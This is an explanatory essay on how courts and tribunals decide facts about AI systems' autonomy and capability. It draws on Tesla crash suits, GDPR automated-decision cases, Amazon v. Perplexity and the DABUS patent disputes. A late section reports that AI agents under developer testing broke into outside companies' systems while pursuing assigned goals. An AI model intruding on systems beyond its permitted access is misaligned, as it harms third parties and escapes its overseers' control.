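# How courts and tribunals establish facts about an AI system's autonomy and capability

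## How courts decide facts, and how AI systems are tested

Judges, juries, tribunals and regulators increasingly have to decide what an AI system did by itself and what it is able to do. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph, went through the wall of a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system was engaged, but Tesla's head of AI said the driver had overridden it by flooring the accelerator. The woman's family has sued the driver and Tesla. According to *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026), everyone agrees that the crash happened, and the dispute is about what the car was doing.

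That is a dispute about autonomy, the degree to which a system performs a task, decides or acts without a human doing so. It could easily also become a dispute about capability, which is what a system can reliably do when someone sets it up and prompts it to do it. For instance, the family's lawyers might ask whether the software could have stopped the car despite the driver's foot. Such questions go to the fact-finder, meaning the judge, jury, tribunal or agency that decides what happened or what is true.

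The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, published preliminary information in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) that partly supports both accounts. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's driver-assistance software, but data from the car indicate that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, though some press reports implied that it had. The Next Web wrote in *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* that the NTSB had blamed the driver and not the software, while Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room*, wrote only that the data suggested the software was not to blame. According to The Next Web, the driver also told police that he had passed out, which is at least compatible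 with the data, since an unconscious person can press a pedal.

### The path of a disputed fact

A lawsuit begins with pleadings, the documents in which each side sets out what it alleges, admits and denies. The family alleges in its petition that Tesla and the driver were negligent, and repeats the driver's statement that the system was on. Whatever the defendants admit is no longer in dispute.

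The next stage is discovery (called disclosure in many countries), when a party can make its opponent hand over evidence. In a case about an AI system, the most important evidence is often a log, which is a record of the system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal state made while it runs. Usually only the company has it. In ABC News's *Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode* (2026), the family's lawyer, Ryan Zehl, said that Tesla's cars send a "collision snapshot" to the company's servers after a significant crash. "We don't have it. We will request it," he said.

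A jury may never see evidence that a party holds, because the judge first rules on admissibility, which is whether the fact-finder may consider the evidence at all. How much weight the evidence gets is a separate question. Judges screen expert opinion in this way, and some kinds of document are barred outright. Under the U.S. Code, no part of an NTSB report on an accident may be admitted as evidence in a civil action for damages over that accident. The federal regulation in eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* limits the bar to the report containing the Board's own determinations, such as probable cause, and allows the investigators' factual report. So the Katy jury could well see the accelerator data and never learn what the NTSB concluded from them. Litigants sometimes rely on barred reports anyway. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter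 company's case in which a federal court in Washington State struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

At trial the fact-finder weighs the admitted evidence and decides, yes or no, whether each disputed fact has been proved. "There is no room for a finding that it might have happened," Lord Hoffmann said in the House of Lords' *In re B (Children)* (2008). A fact counts as 1 if a party proves it and 0 otherwise. This matters for AI systems because most of the scientific evidence about them consists of percentages.

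Only questions of fact go through this process, such as whether the driver pressed the pedal to 100%. The judge decides questions of law, such as whether a carmaker owes any duty to a person standing in her own front room, from statutes and earlier cases. Some questions are mixed. Montana Courts' *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* defines these as questions where the facts are settled, the law is undisputed, and the issue is whether the facts satisfy the law. "Was the car driving itself?" may be a mixed question. Suppose everyone accepts that the software was on and that the driver's foot was down. They would still have to settle what "driving itself" means, and Tesla classes the software as Level 2, an industry category in which the driver stays fully responsible throughout.

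Whether a question counts as fact or law matters on appeal. A standard of review is how closely a court checks facts that an agency or a lower court has already found. Montana's Supreme Court decides questions of law and mixed questions afresh, but it will overturn a trial judge's finding of fact if the record leaves it with a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge made a mistake. Georgetown Law's *Identifying and Understanding Standards of Review* (2019) ranks US decisions by deference, which means accepting another body's reasonable judgment in place of the reviewing court's own. Questions of law get no deference, a judge's findings of fact get a little, and jury verdicts and formal agency decisions get more. When someone challenges an NTSB order in court, for example, the Board's findings of fact are "conclusive" under the U.S. Code if substantial evidence supports them. A mistaken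 finding about an AI system is therefore hard to overturn, so the time to contest it is at the first hearing.

### Burdens and standards of proof

*Section 6 Persuasion and Production*, a practitioners' text that draws on a Missouri Supreme Court decision, separates the burden of proof into two duties. The burden of production is the duty to introduce enough evidence for the issue to reach the fact-finder. A party that fails to do so loses as a matter of law, often before trial. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the fact-finder. If the evidence leaves real doubt, the party with this burden loses.

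In the Katy suit, the family would ordinarily carry both burdens against Tesla. The driver's statement might be enough to get the claim to a jury. If Tesla then produces the accelerator data, no rule requires the family to answer, but staying silent would be unwise. Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, call this practical pressure a third kind of burden, the tactical burden, and warn that legal systems treat burdens of proof differently. A presumption can also change what each side must prove. It is a rule that treats one fact as true once a party shows another, usually until the opponent disproves the presumed fact.

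The standard of proof is how sure the fact-finder must be. In most civil cases it is "more likely than not", which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. Lord Simon of Glaisdale put it in 1974 as odds of at least 51 to 49, a passage quoted in a UK Supreme Court speech. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over overtime pay, the US Supreme Court explained that this standard is the default because the two sides share the risk of error roughly equally.

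"Clear and convincing evidence" is a more demanding standard, which roughly means that the fact must be highly probable. US civil courts require it when a statute or the Constitution does, and in a few other cases where the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual, such as stripping someone of citizenship. The employees in *E.M.D. Sales* wanted the employer to meet this standard, partly because employers control much of the evidence. The justices unanimously refused, reasoning that the same imbalance exists in discrimination cases, where the ordinary standard applies. After this ruling, courts seem unlikely to raise the standard of proof against AI companies simply because the companies hold the logs.

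Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which judges generally decline to express as a number. Prosecutors have charged the Katy driver with manslaughter, as ABC11 reported in *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), so in that case the standard protects him. A civil jury could therefore decide from the accelerator data that the driver was to blame, while a criminal jury could see the same data and remain in doubt, without either being mistaken.

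### Who finds the facts and who calls the experts

In a US damages trial, a lay jury typically decides the facts, and each side hires and calls its own experts. English civil courts nearly always leave the facts to a single judge, who gives written reasons. The High Court's entire judgment in *Briggs v Drylined Homes Limited* (2023), a claim over a death from an asbestos-related cancer, concerns two findings of fact. As in the US, the parties supply most of the experts. The trial judge in *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* had to choose between rival explanations of a fire, and preferred the council's theory of a discarded cigarette end mainly because of an assessment of the expert witnesses.

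Continental civil courts, such as those of Germany and France, also use professional judges, but the court itself commonly appoints the technical expert, and the parties comment on the expert's report. Germany's civil standard of proof is formally stricter than England's, because the judge must be convinced that a fact is true, not merely think it more likely than not.

Administrative tribunals and agencies vary a lot. Officials or specialist members find the facts, often under looser rules of evidence than courts do, and an agency may have its own technical staff. One party must still bear the burden of persuasion. In *Schaffer v. Weast*, a case about hearings on the schooling of children with disabilities, the US Supreme Court placed that burden on the party seeking relief, as is typical.

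### What AI tests measure

Elon Musk responded publicly to the Katy crash by saying that a high-speed crash made no sense because Full Self-Driving "drives slowly through neighborhood streets". He was arguing from how the system usually behaves, while Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, argued from data about the evening of the crash. A court can use both kinds of evidence, but AI researchers mostly produce the first kind, general facts about a system, which someone then has to connect to the event in dispute.

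They get these facts from evaluations, which are structured tests meant to measure what a system can do or tends to do. The simplest is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a fixed scoring method. Software can mark multiple-choice answers, but open-ended answers usually need a human or AI grader. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) advises against using an AI grader from the same model family as the system being tested, because models tend to score their own output more favorably.

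An agent task is closer to real work. The system might be given a computer and a faulty program, and have to plan, use tools and correct its own mistakes until the program runs. Carro and colleagues point out that in some of these tests the system chooses the intermediate steps, while in others a human dictates them. This difference is crucial for a court assessing autonomy, because a high score is weak evidence of what the system does alone if a person chose the steps.

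A human uplift study measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers typically give one group the system, withhold it from a comparable group, set both the same task and compare the results. Carro and colleagues leave such studies out of their framework because the studies measure an effect on people, with the AI's help as the "intervention". But they bear directly on many claims of dangerous capability, meaning a capability that could enable severe harm, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon. If the allegation is that a model helps novices cause such harm, the best evidence is a comparison of what novices achieve with and without it.

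All of these results depend on elicitation, the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a system's best performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI capability, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration. It cites the evaluation group Apollo Research, which observed that models often fail when given a bare question and no tools, then succeed with a better set-up. Lawyers could exploit the fact that a success shows the system can do the task, at least in that configuration, while a failure may show only that the testers did not try hard enough.

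The system tested must also be the system in dispute. Carro and colleagues want testers to record the system's name and version, whether anyone has fine-tuned it (trained it further for a purpose), the tools it had, its settings and the computing power it was allowed. A test of last year's version, or of a model without the web access that customers get, may be scientifically sound but have little bearing on the case.

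Capability also differs from propensity, which is what a system tends to do in ordinary use. Capability tests often borrow from the theory behind school examinations, where the chance of success depends on the gap between ability $\theta$ and difficulty $b$. In the simplest version, $P = 1/(1+e^{-(\theta-b)})$, so a system whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and more ability always raises its chance of success. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) instead models propensity with a curve that rises and then falls, so success is likely only if the propensity lies within a band $[b_l, b_u]$ that suits the task. For example, a car joining a highway needs enough boldness to merge at all, but not so much that it hits someone.

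The same paper lists faults in existing propensity tests. Many consist of asking the system what it would do, outside any situation with real consequences, and many do not separate propensity from capability. A model that never writes malicious code in a test may have no tendency to write it, or may just be bad at it.

A model's propensities can also change. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes how researchers can use system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3 and then estimate its position from its answers. If a few lines of instructions can shift a model's propensities, a party relying on propensity evidence ought to show which instructions the system had at the time.

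Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds when it repeats a task, and the level required to support a claim depends on the use. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish ten independent steps without error only about 35% of the time, which is far too low for a driver. But if a system succeeds at a harmful task in just 5% of attempts, someone who can make 50 independent attempts has about a 92% chance of at least one success. The fact-finder cannot determine from the test result whether a 5% success rate makes the system "able" to do the task.

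### Facts that courts never find

Many cases end without a finding about the AI system. Sometimes the parties agree on the fact, by admitting it in the pleadings or by signing a stipulation, a written agreement that the court accepts as settling the point. The employer in *E.M.D. Sales* never denied that its staff worked more than 40 hours a week without overtime pay, so nobody had to prove it. Parties may concede a technical point because it is true or because contesting it would cost more than it is worth. The concession does not ordinarily bind anyone else.

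A court can also assume the fact for the sake of argument. When a defendant asks a US judge to dismiss a case at the outset, the judge generally takes the factual allegations in the complaint as true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. Later in a case, the judge may say that even if the software was steering, the claim fails for some other reason. Readers can easily mistake such a passage for a finding that the software was steering, though no one has tested the evidence.

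A case may also end without a finding about the AI system. The plaintiff may have sued too late or in the wrong court, or a contract may rule the claim out. Very often the parties settle. In 2026, Tesla settled a suit over an Autopilot crash into a fire truck just before a jury could decide it, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026). As a result, the next plaintiff has no jury finding about what Autopilot did in that crash.

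## Did the system act on its own? The legal tests of autonomy

Courts use the word "autonomous" for at least four different facts: who performed a task, such as steering a car; who made a decision, such as refusing a loan; who the law treats as having acted, which may be a person who was absent at the time; and who originated a picture or an invention. A system can be autonomous in one of these senses and not in another, so it is risky to apply a finding from one kind of case to another.

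### Who performs the task

For cars, lawyers and regulators mostly rely on J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. It starts from the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens on it, but not choosing the destination. Most disputes concern Levels 2, 3 and 4, which divide this task as follows.

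| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and responds | Takes over if something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | System | Human | Human |
| 3 | System | System | Human, when the system requests it |
| 4 | System | System | System |

All three levels apply only in the conditions the maker designed the system for, such as highways in good weather. The line between Levels 2 and 3 matters most in court. Someone using a Level 2 system is still driving, even if they have not touched the wheel for an hour, because watching the road is part of driving. At Level 3 they may look away, but they must respond when the system signals them to take over.

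A level describes what the maker intended the product to do, not what happened in a particular case. Under J3016, a car designed for Level 4 still counts as Level 4 during road tests, when a test driver supervises it throughout. The level is therefore weak evidence of who was responsible for a given crash, as a prosecution in Arizona showed.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was controlling the steering and speed. It had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to supervise, and the evidence against her was about whether she was paying attention. Cabin video showed her looking down, and a streaming service's records showed that her phone was playing a television show. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. She pleaded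 guilty to endangerment in 2023, so no jury decided who had been driving. If Uber was aiming for a car that needed no driver, the car was Level 4 under the standard, but Arizona still punished its human supervisor.

Some legislatures have written their own tests. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment, rather than an individual, controls it and no individual is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". The Act applies this test to a vehicle's design when officials authorize it, not to a particular journey after a crash, so a car does not count as autonomous merely because its supervisor falls asleep and stops monitoring it.

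Texas took a different approach in 2017 and made the owner of an automated driving system its "operator" for traffic-law purposes while the system is engaged. But the statute covered only systems that can perform the whole driving task without human supervision. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 product and falls outside that definition, so the driver in the Katy crash would be the operator even if the software had been steering until he pressed the pedal.

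A driver can be performing the driving task while the manufacturer is at fault for how it designed or described the product. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the blame for a fatal crash in which Autopilot was on and the driver had his foot on the accelerator. A California administrative judge has ruled that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. To establish who performed the task, a fact-finder needs records of whether the feature was engaged, whether the car was in conditions the feature was meant for, what the human did with the controls, and, at Level 3, when the system prompted the human to take over.

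### Who makes the decision

When a system sorts loan applications or flags suspicious accounts, a human is usually involved, and the dispute is over whether that human decided anything.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. The leading judgment from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved.

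A lender had turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. If that was right, Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA.

The CJEU set out three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have the required effect. It then held that producing the score is itself a decision if the score plays a "determining role" in whether the customer gets credit. This effectively moved the decision from the bank to SCHUFA, the credit agency. It therefore no longer matters much whether a bank employee looked at the file afterwards, because nobody disputed that software produced the score. The judges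 were worried about a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not, because it generally does not have the information.

The factual basis for this was thin. The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the facts to the national court that refers the question, here the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU accepted this finding without putting a number on "almost all". The finding also covers only bad scores. A bank might refuse nearly everyone with a bad score and still decide for itself about everyone else, in which case the score would determine refusals but not approvals. In a later case, the obvious evidence would be the scoring company's own figures on how often its clients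 depart from its scores.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced the more common situation, in which a company says its staff check the software's recommendations. On 4 April 2023 it ruled on claims by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said that software detected possible fraud, a specialist team then investigated, and two employees had to agree before an account was permanently closed. In 2021 the lower court had accepted this explanation and found "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

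The appeal judges wanted evidence that the review had made a difference. Uber said that its risk team in Krakow had investigated each case by hand, but it did not show that this work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", as Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, translates the judgment. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, there were no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after the first warning before deciding whether to close the account.

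The court considered each driver's case separately, as BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes. It found that the decisions about three of them were solely automated, because Uber had not explained how a human influenced the decisions and there was no sign that anyone had contacted the drivers. For the fourth, Uber said it had held a personal interview before closing the account, which nobody disputed. The court found human intervention sufficiently plausible and rejected that driver's claim, even though Uber had used the same software and procedure for all four.

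The interview is decent but not conclusive evidence, because it proves that a human spoke to the driver but not that the human was free to reach a different decision. European data protection regulators have a stricter test, which requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*).

A high rate of agreement between staff and software can be misleading evidence that human review is symbolic. Suppose that software flags 100 accounts for fraud and is wrong about ten of them. Careful reviewers who catch eight of the ten mistakes will still agree with the software 92% of the time, which is close to the 100% rate of reviewers who approve everything. A court would learn more from how staff handled a sample of wrongly flagged accounts, or from the time they spent on each file, than from the overall agreement rate.

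The finding also determined what the drivers could learn. They had asked how the companies' algorithms matched them with passengers, set prices and scored them for fraud. Metikoš explains that the court limited the GDPR's right to information about the logic of a decision to solely automated decisions, and argues that this reading is too narrow. In 2020, the Austrian data protection authority had allowed such a request for a decision that was not fully automated. Under the Dutch reading, claimants may need to know how the system works to prove that no human made the decision, but they are entitled to that information only if the decision was solely automated.

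In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost EUR 825 million over automated decisions about drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Uber disputes part of this. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions* reports that the company says it has never automated permanent deactivation. Records from 2018 to 2022, the period in question, ought to resolve that factual disagreement. Uber also says that the temporary suspensions were usually brief, but this concerns how much a suspension matters to a driver, not whether a human ordered it.

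North America has no general rule like Article 22, but companies and governments there still argue that a human made the decision, and their reasons vary by case. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes three examples.

In *Huskey v. State Farm*, two Black homeowners allege that the insurer scrutinizes Black policyholders' claims more than those of white policyholders. State Farm admits to using almost two dozen automated or rules-based tools to route claims and help identify possible fraud, but says that employees handle each claim at their own discretion. That discretion matters because in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let a huge group of employees sue together when local managers had made the disputed decisions individually. If one algorithm treated everyone's claim the same way, the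 homeowners can point to a common practice and sue as a class. But if thousands of employees used their own judgment, State Farm may be able to make policyholders sue one by one, whether or not its tools are biased.

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* is about nH Predict, a model that the insurer used in deciding whether older patients should get care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth says that the model only guided physicians, who made the decisions. Its policies promised patients that physicians would decide, and the patients say it broke that promise. The court let the contract claims proceed. If the patients can prove that physicians merely signed what the model produced, they will have both rebutted UnitedHealth's account and proved the breach.

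The plaintiffs also rely on an error rate of about 90%. According to the complaint, this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the model's error rate over all patients could be far lower. The figure is also weak evidence about autonomy, because a physician making the decisions could be wrong just as often.

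The Federal Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Mehrara v. Canada*. Canadian immigration officers use a tool called Chinook, which condenses an applicant's details and lets the officer choose from prepared reasons for refusal. A refused visa applicant argued that the tool constrained the officer. The government described Chinook as a user interface, and the court accepted that it had not constrained the officer's reasoning. As Cen and colleagues point out, this finding also settled the argument over evidence. The officer's working notes counted as irrelevant because the tool had not decided anything, and staff had deleted the spreadsheets under a daily routine.

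The Canadian court looked for a human who made the final choice and found one. The reasoning in *SCHUFA* would have required it to ask how strongly the officer relied on what the screen showed. Mehrara's lawyer raised roughly that point when she asked whether an officer who sees one shortened row of evidence is "really making a decision" on the application. Nobody tested this. Officers could, for example, review the same sample of applications with and without the tool, and a tribunal could see how many results changed.

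### Whose act it is in law

Sometimes everyone agrees that a program acted without human intervention, and the court has to decide which person is legally bound by what the program did.

*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, arose from trades between computer programs on a cryptocurrency exchange. A technical error by the exchange, Quoine, left its market short of price data. B2C2, a trading firm, had written a fallback price into its program for such situations, so the program sold ether for about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 knew the buyers were making a mistake. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening.

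The majority held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from when he wrote the program until the contracts were formed. The programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so any knowledge behind the trades had to come from him. His testimony about why he had chosen the fallback price was therefore the most important evidence. The judges accepted that he had not been planning to exploit anyone's error, and B2C2 won on the contract claim. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest, reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and on that test the trades would have been set aside.

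The majority's test is hard to apply to a modern language model. The developers do not write the model's answers, and the same question may produce different answers on different days. A developer would usually have had nothing in mind about a particular sale. The trial judge had said that a different approach might be needed for a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own, but the case did not require anyone to decide what that approach would be.

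British Columbia's online Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. A chatbot on the airline's website had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, but the airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages.

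In *Moffatt*, a screenshot of the chatbot's answer was enough to prove the case. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not need any, because a company is responsible for the information on its website whether an employee wrote it or software generated it. The tribunal made no finding about what the chatbot could do or how independently it acted, although the decision is often cited as a ruling on AI.

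The most detailed ruling on agents is *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided on 4 August 2026. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would let Amazon block it. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, which applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorization.

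In March 2026 the trial judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the central question for her was whose permission counted, and she held that Amazon's refusal outweighed the user's consent. The appeal judges started with who was accessing Amazon's site. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the technical facts they relied on. The browser on the user's own computer fetches the page from Amazon. The assistant then sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for what to do on the page. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

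The court concluded that the user, not the assistant, accesses Amazon's computers, though with the assistant's help. The statute applies to persons, and the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Since the statute also creates crimes, the judges resolved doubts against liability, partly because Amazon's theory might have exposed ordinary users to prosecution.

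The court found that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it needs direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). This is a finding about autonomy in the everyday sense, but it does not explain the result. The route that the data took helped Perplexity, whereas dependence on its servers for every step would, if anything, be a reason to hold it responsible. Amazon argued more or less this when it said that the servers were not passive.

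The ruling is also narrower than some headlines suggested. The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on this claim, and it expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other contexts, such as tort (the law of civil wrongs). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant in September. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that a software provider that helps its users enough will become the legally relevant actor, and that nobody knows how much help is enough.

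On 2 December 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Kansas also held a user responsible, and this time the user lost. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a trademark case, a court order required anyone who "intends to submit" the other side's confidential documents to an AI tool to certify certain safeguards first. Alan Tillman, who was representing himself, gave an AI agent access to a folder on his computer that held Airbnb's documents. He told Airbnb's lawyers, "Nothing has been uploaded." According to Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, the judge ruled that giving the agent access was submitting the documents.

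Almost all the evidence came from Tillman. He described the arrangement in an email and conceded at his deposition that AI had examined an expert's report. He had also proposed rewriting the order so that a program's "intentional selection, retrieval, indexing, or review" of a document would count as submitting it, and the judge noted that his conduct would violate that version too. So the court was willing to describe a program as reviewing documents intentionally, but it treated the submission as Tillman's act. The case would have been much harder if the agent had opened a folder he had told it to leave alone, because the judge relied on the access he chose to give it.

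These four cases attribute the act, or the knowledge behind it, to the programmer in Singapore, the company running the chatbot in British Columbia, and the user in California and Kansas. The results differ partly because the legal questions differ. A court applying contract law has to determine what a party knew, while a hacking statute requires someone who gained entry. No court in these cases had to decide how capable or independent the software was in general.

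### Who originated a work or an invention

Patent and copyright cases come closest to a dispute about machine creativity, but they contain surprisingly little evidence of it. Most of them involve Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist who says that his systems invent and create without him. He applied in many countries for patents naming his system DABUS as the inventor, and in the US he tried to register the copyright in a picture with another system, the Creativity Machine, as its author.

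In US patent law, the inventor is whoever conceives the invention, meaning whoever forms a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". Applying that test to DABUS could have taken weeks of expert evidence on what Thaler put into the system, what came out, and who recognized that the output was useful. The leading courts did not need this evidence. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor under the Patent Act, so it made no difference whether DABUS had actually done the inventing. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result under British law in 2023.

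The UK judges noted that Thaler had never claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool, and said that the result might well have been different if he had. In Australia, the full Federal Court observed that nobody had explored whether the application had a human inventor, even though Thaler owned the DABUS code and the computer it ran on. In the copyright case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), Thaler did eventually argue that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. The court refused to consider the argument because he had not properly raised it with the Copyright Office.

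Thaler's cases are therefore poor evidence that AI systems were inventing things on their own by 2018, when he filed the first DABUS applications. He claimed that DABUS had done so, and his opponents, who won on other grounds, had no reason to spend money disproving it.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice came closer to addressing the facts in 2024. It allowed an application that named Thaler as the inventor and stated that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. The court said that, according to scientific knowledge at the time, no system searched for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. This claim about the technology can go out of date. It also sets a very demanding test of autonomy, since hardly any system or human inventor works without preparation by someone else.

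When a person claims to be the author of something made with AI, how they made it becomes evidence. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court held that a man who made a picture with an image generator was its author because he had chosen the prompts, adjusted the settings and refined the result. He could show the court those steps. Someone who had done the same work but kept no record of it would have had a harder time proving authorship.

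### Two disputed incidents

In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that, during fighting in Libya the year before, retreating forces were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by drones or by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. Many newspapers took this passage to mean that a drone had, for the first time, hunted down people on its own, but it does not say that. The "or" leaves it unclear which weapons attacked. The statement about programming describes what the Kargu-2 could do, not what it did in any particular attack, and the panel did not identify anyone whom a drone had killed without an operator choosing the target. The manufacturer's chief executive later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an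 operator pressed a button.

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Because this definition depends on what a weapon can do, the Kargu-2 drone might qualify even if an operator chose every target it ever hit. To decide whether a Kargu-2 attacked on its own in Libya, a tribunal would need to know which mode the operator had set, whether the drone still had a data link, and whether a human had picked the target before launch. A drone that loses contact and continues to a target chosen by its operator is performing the task alone, but it has not selected the target.

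The panel had little reason to investigate any of this. Its job was to monitor an arms embargo, and sending the drone to Libya would have broken the embargo whatever mode it flew in. Readers mistook a passing description in its report for a finding about machine autonomy.

In July 2026 it emerged that AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems during tests by the agents' developers. An OpenAI agent got into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had got into three companies. Many people said that the agents had gone "rogue". Mike Masnick disagreed in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), writing that they were doing "literally what they were asked to do", which was to reach a goal by any means necessary. Yet he also reports a general view that the hacking statute probably does not apply, partly because "no human ever made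 the decision to break in".

Both descriptions can be true, because they concern different facts. The agents acted on their own in the sense that they carried out the intrusions without a person directing each step and, on Masnick's account, nobody had chosen those companies as targets. But the project originated with people, who had set the goal and started the tests. "By any means necessary" is Masnick's paraphrase, so a fact-finder would want the actual instructions. Asking for a result is not the same as asking for a break-in, just as a manager who tells a salesperson to win a contract has not usually asked for a bribe.

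In some of Anthropic's tests, the instructions said that everything around the agent was simulated, but a configuration error made this false. The error could matter a great deal for intent, because staff who believed the whole exercise was simulated did not mean to enter anyone's real system. By contrast, an appeals court held that Robert Morris, whose worm spread across the early internet in 1988, had intended the access, and he was convicted even though he had not intended the damage.

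The Ninth Circuit's ruling does not rule out liability for a developer, even if an agent cannot "access" anything under the statute. In the Amazon case, a customer had asked for the shopping, and the customer's own computer made the connection. A laboratory's internal test has no customer, and if the laboratory's machines connected directly to the victim's, the laboratory would lack the fact that helped Perplexity most. Its best argument would be about intent, and the evidence would be the instructions, the test configuration, the logs, and whatever staff knew while the test was running.

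### Degrees of autonomy and yes-or-no answers

One objection to all these tests is that autonomy comes in degrees. A risk team might spend an hour reviewing each account, or five minutes, or three seconds. At some point the review stops being meaningful, but there is no clear cutoff, and two sensible judges could draw the line in different places. A court that has to classify each decision as "solely automated" or not will therefore separate some procedures that are nearly identical and group together some that are very different.

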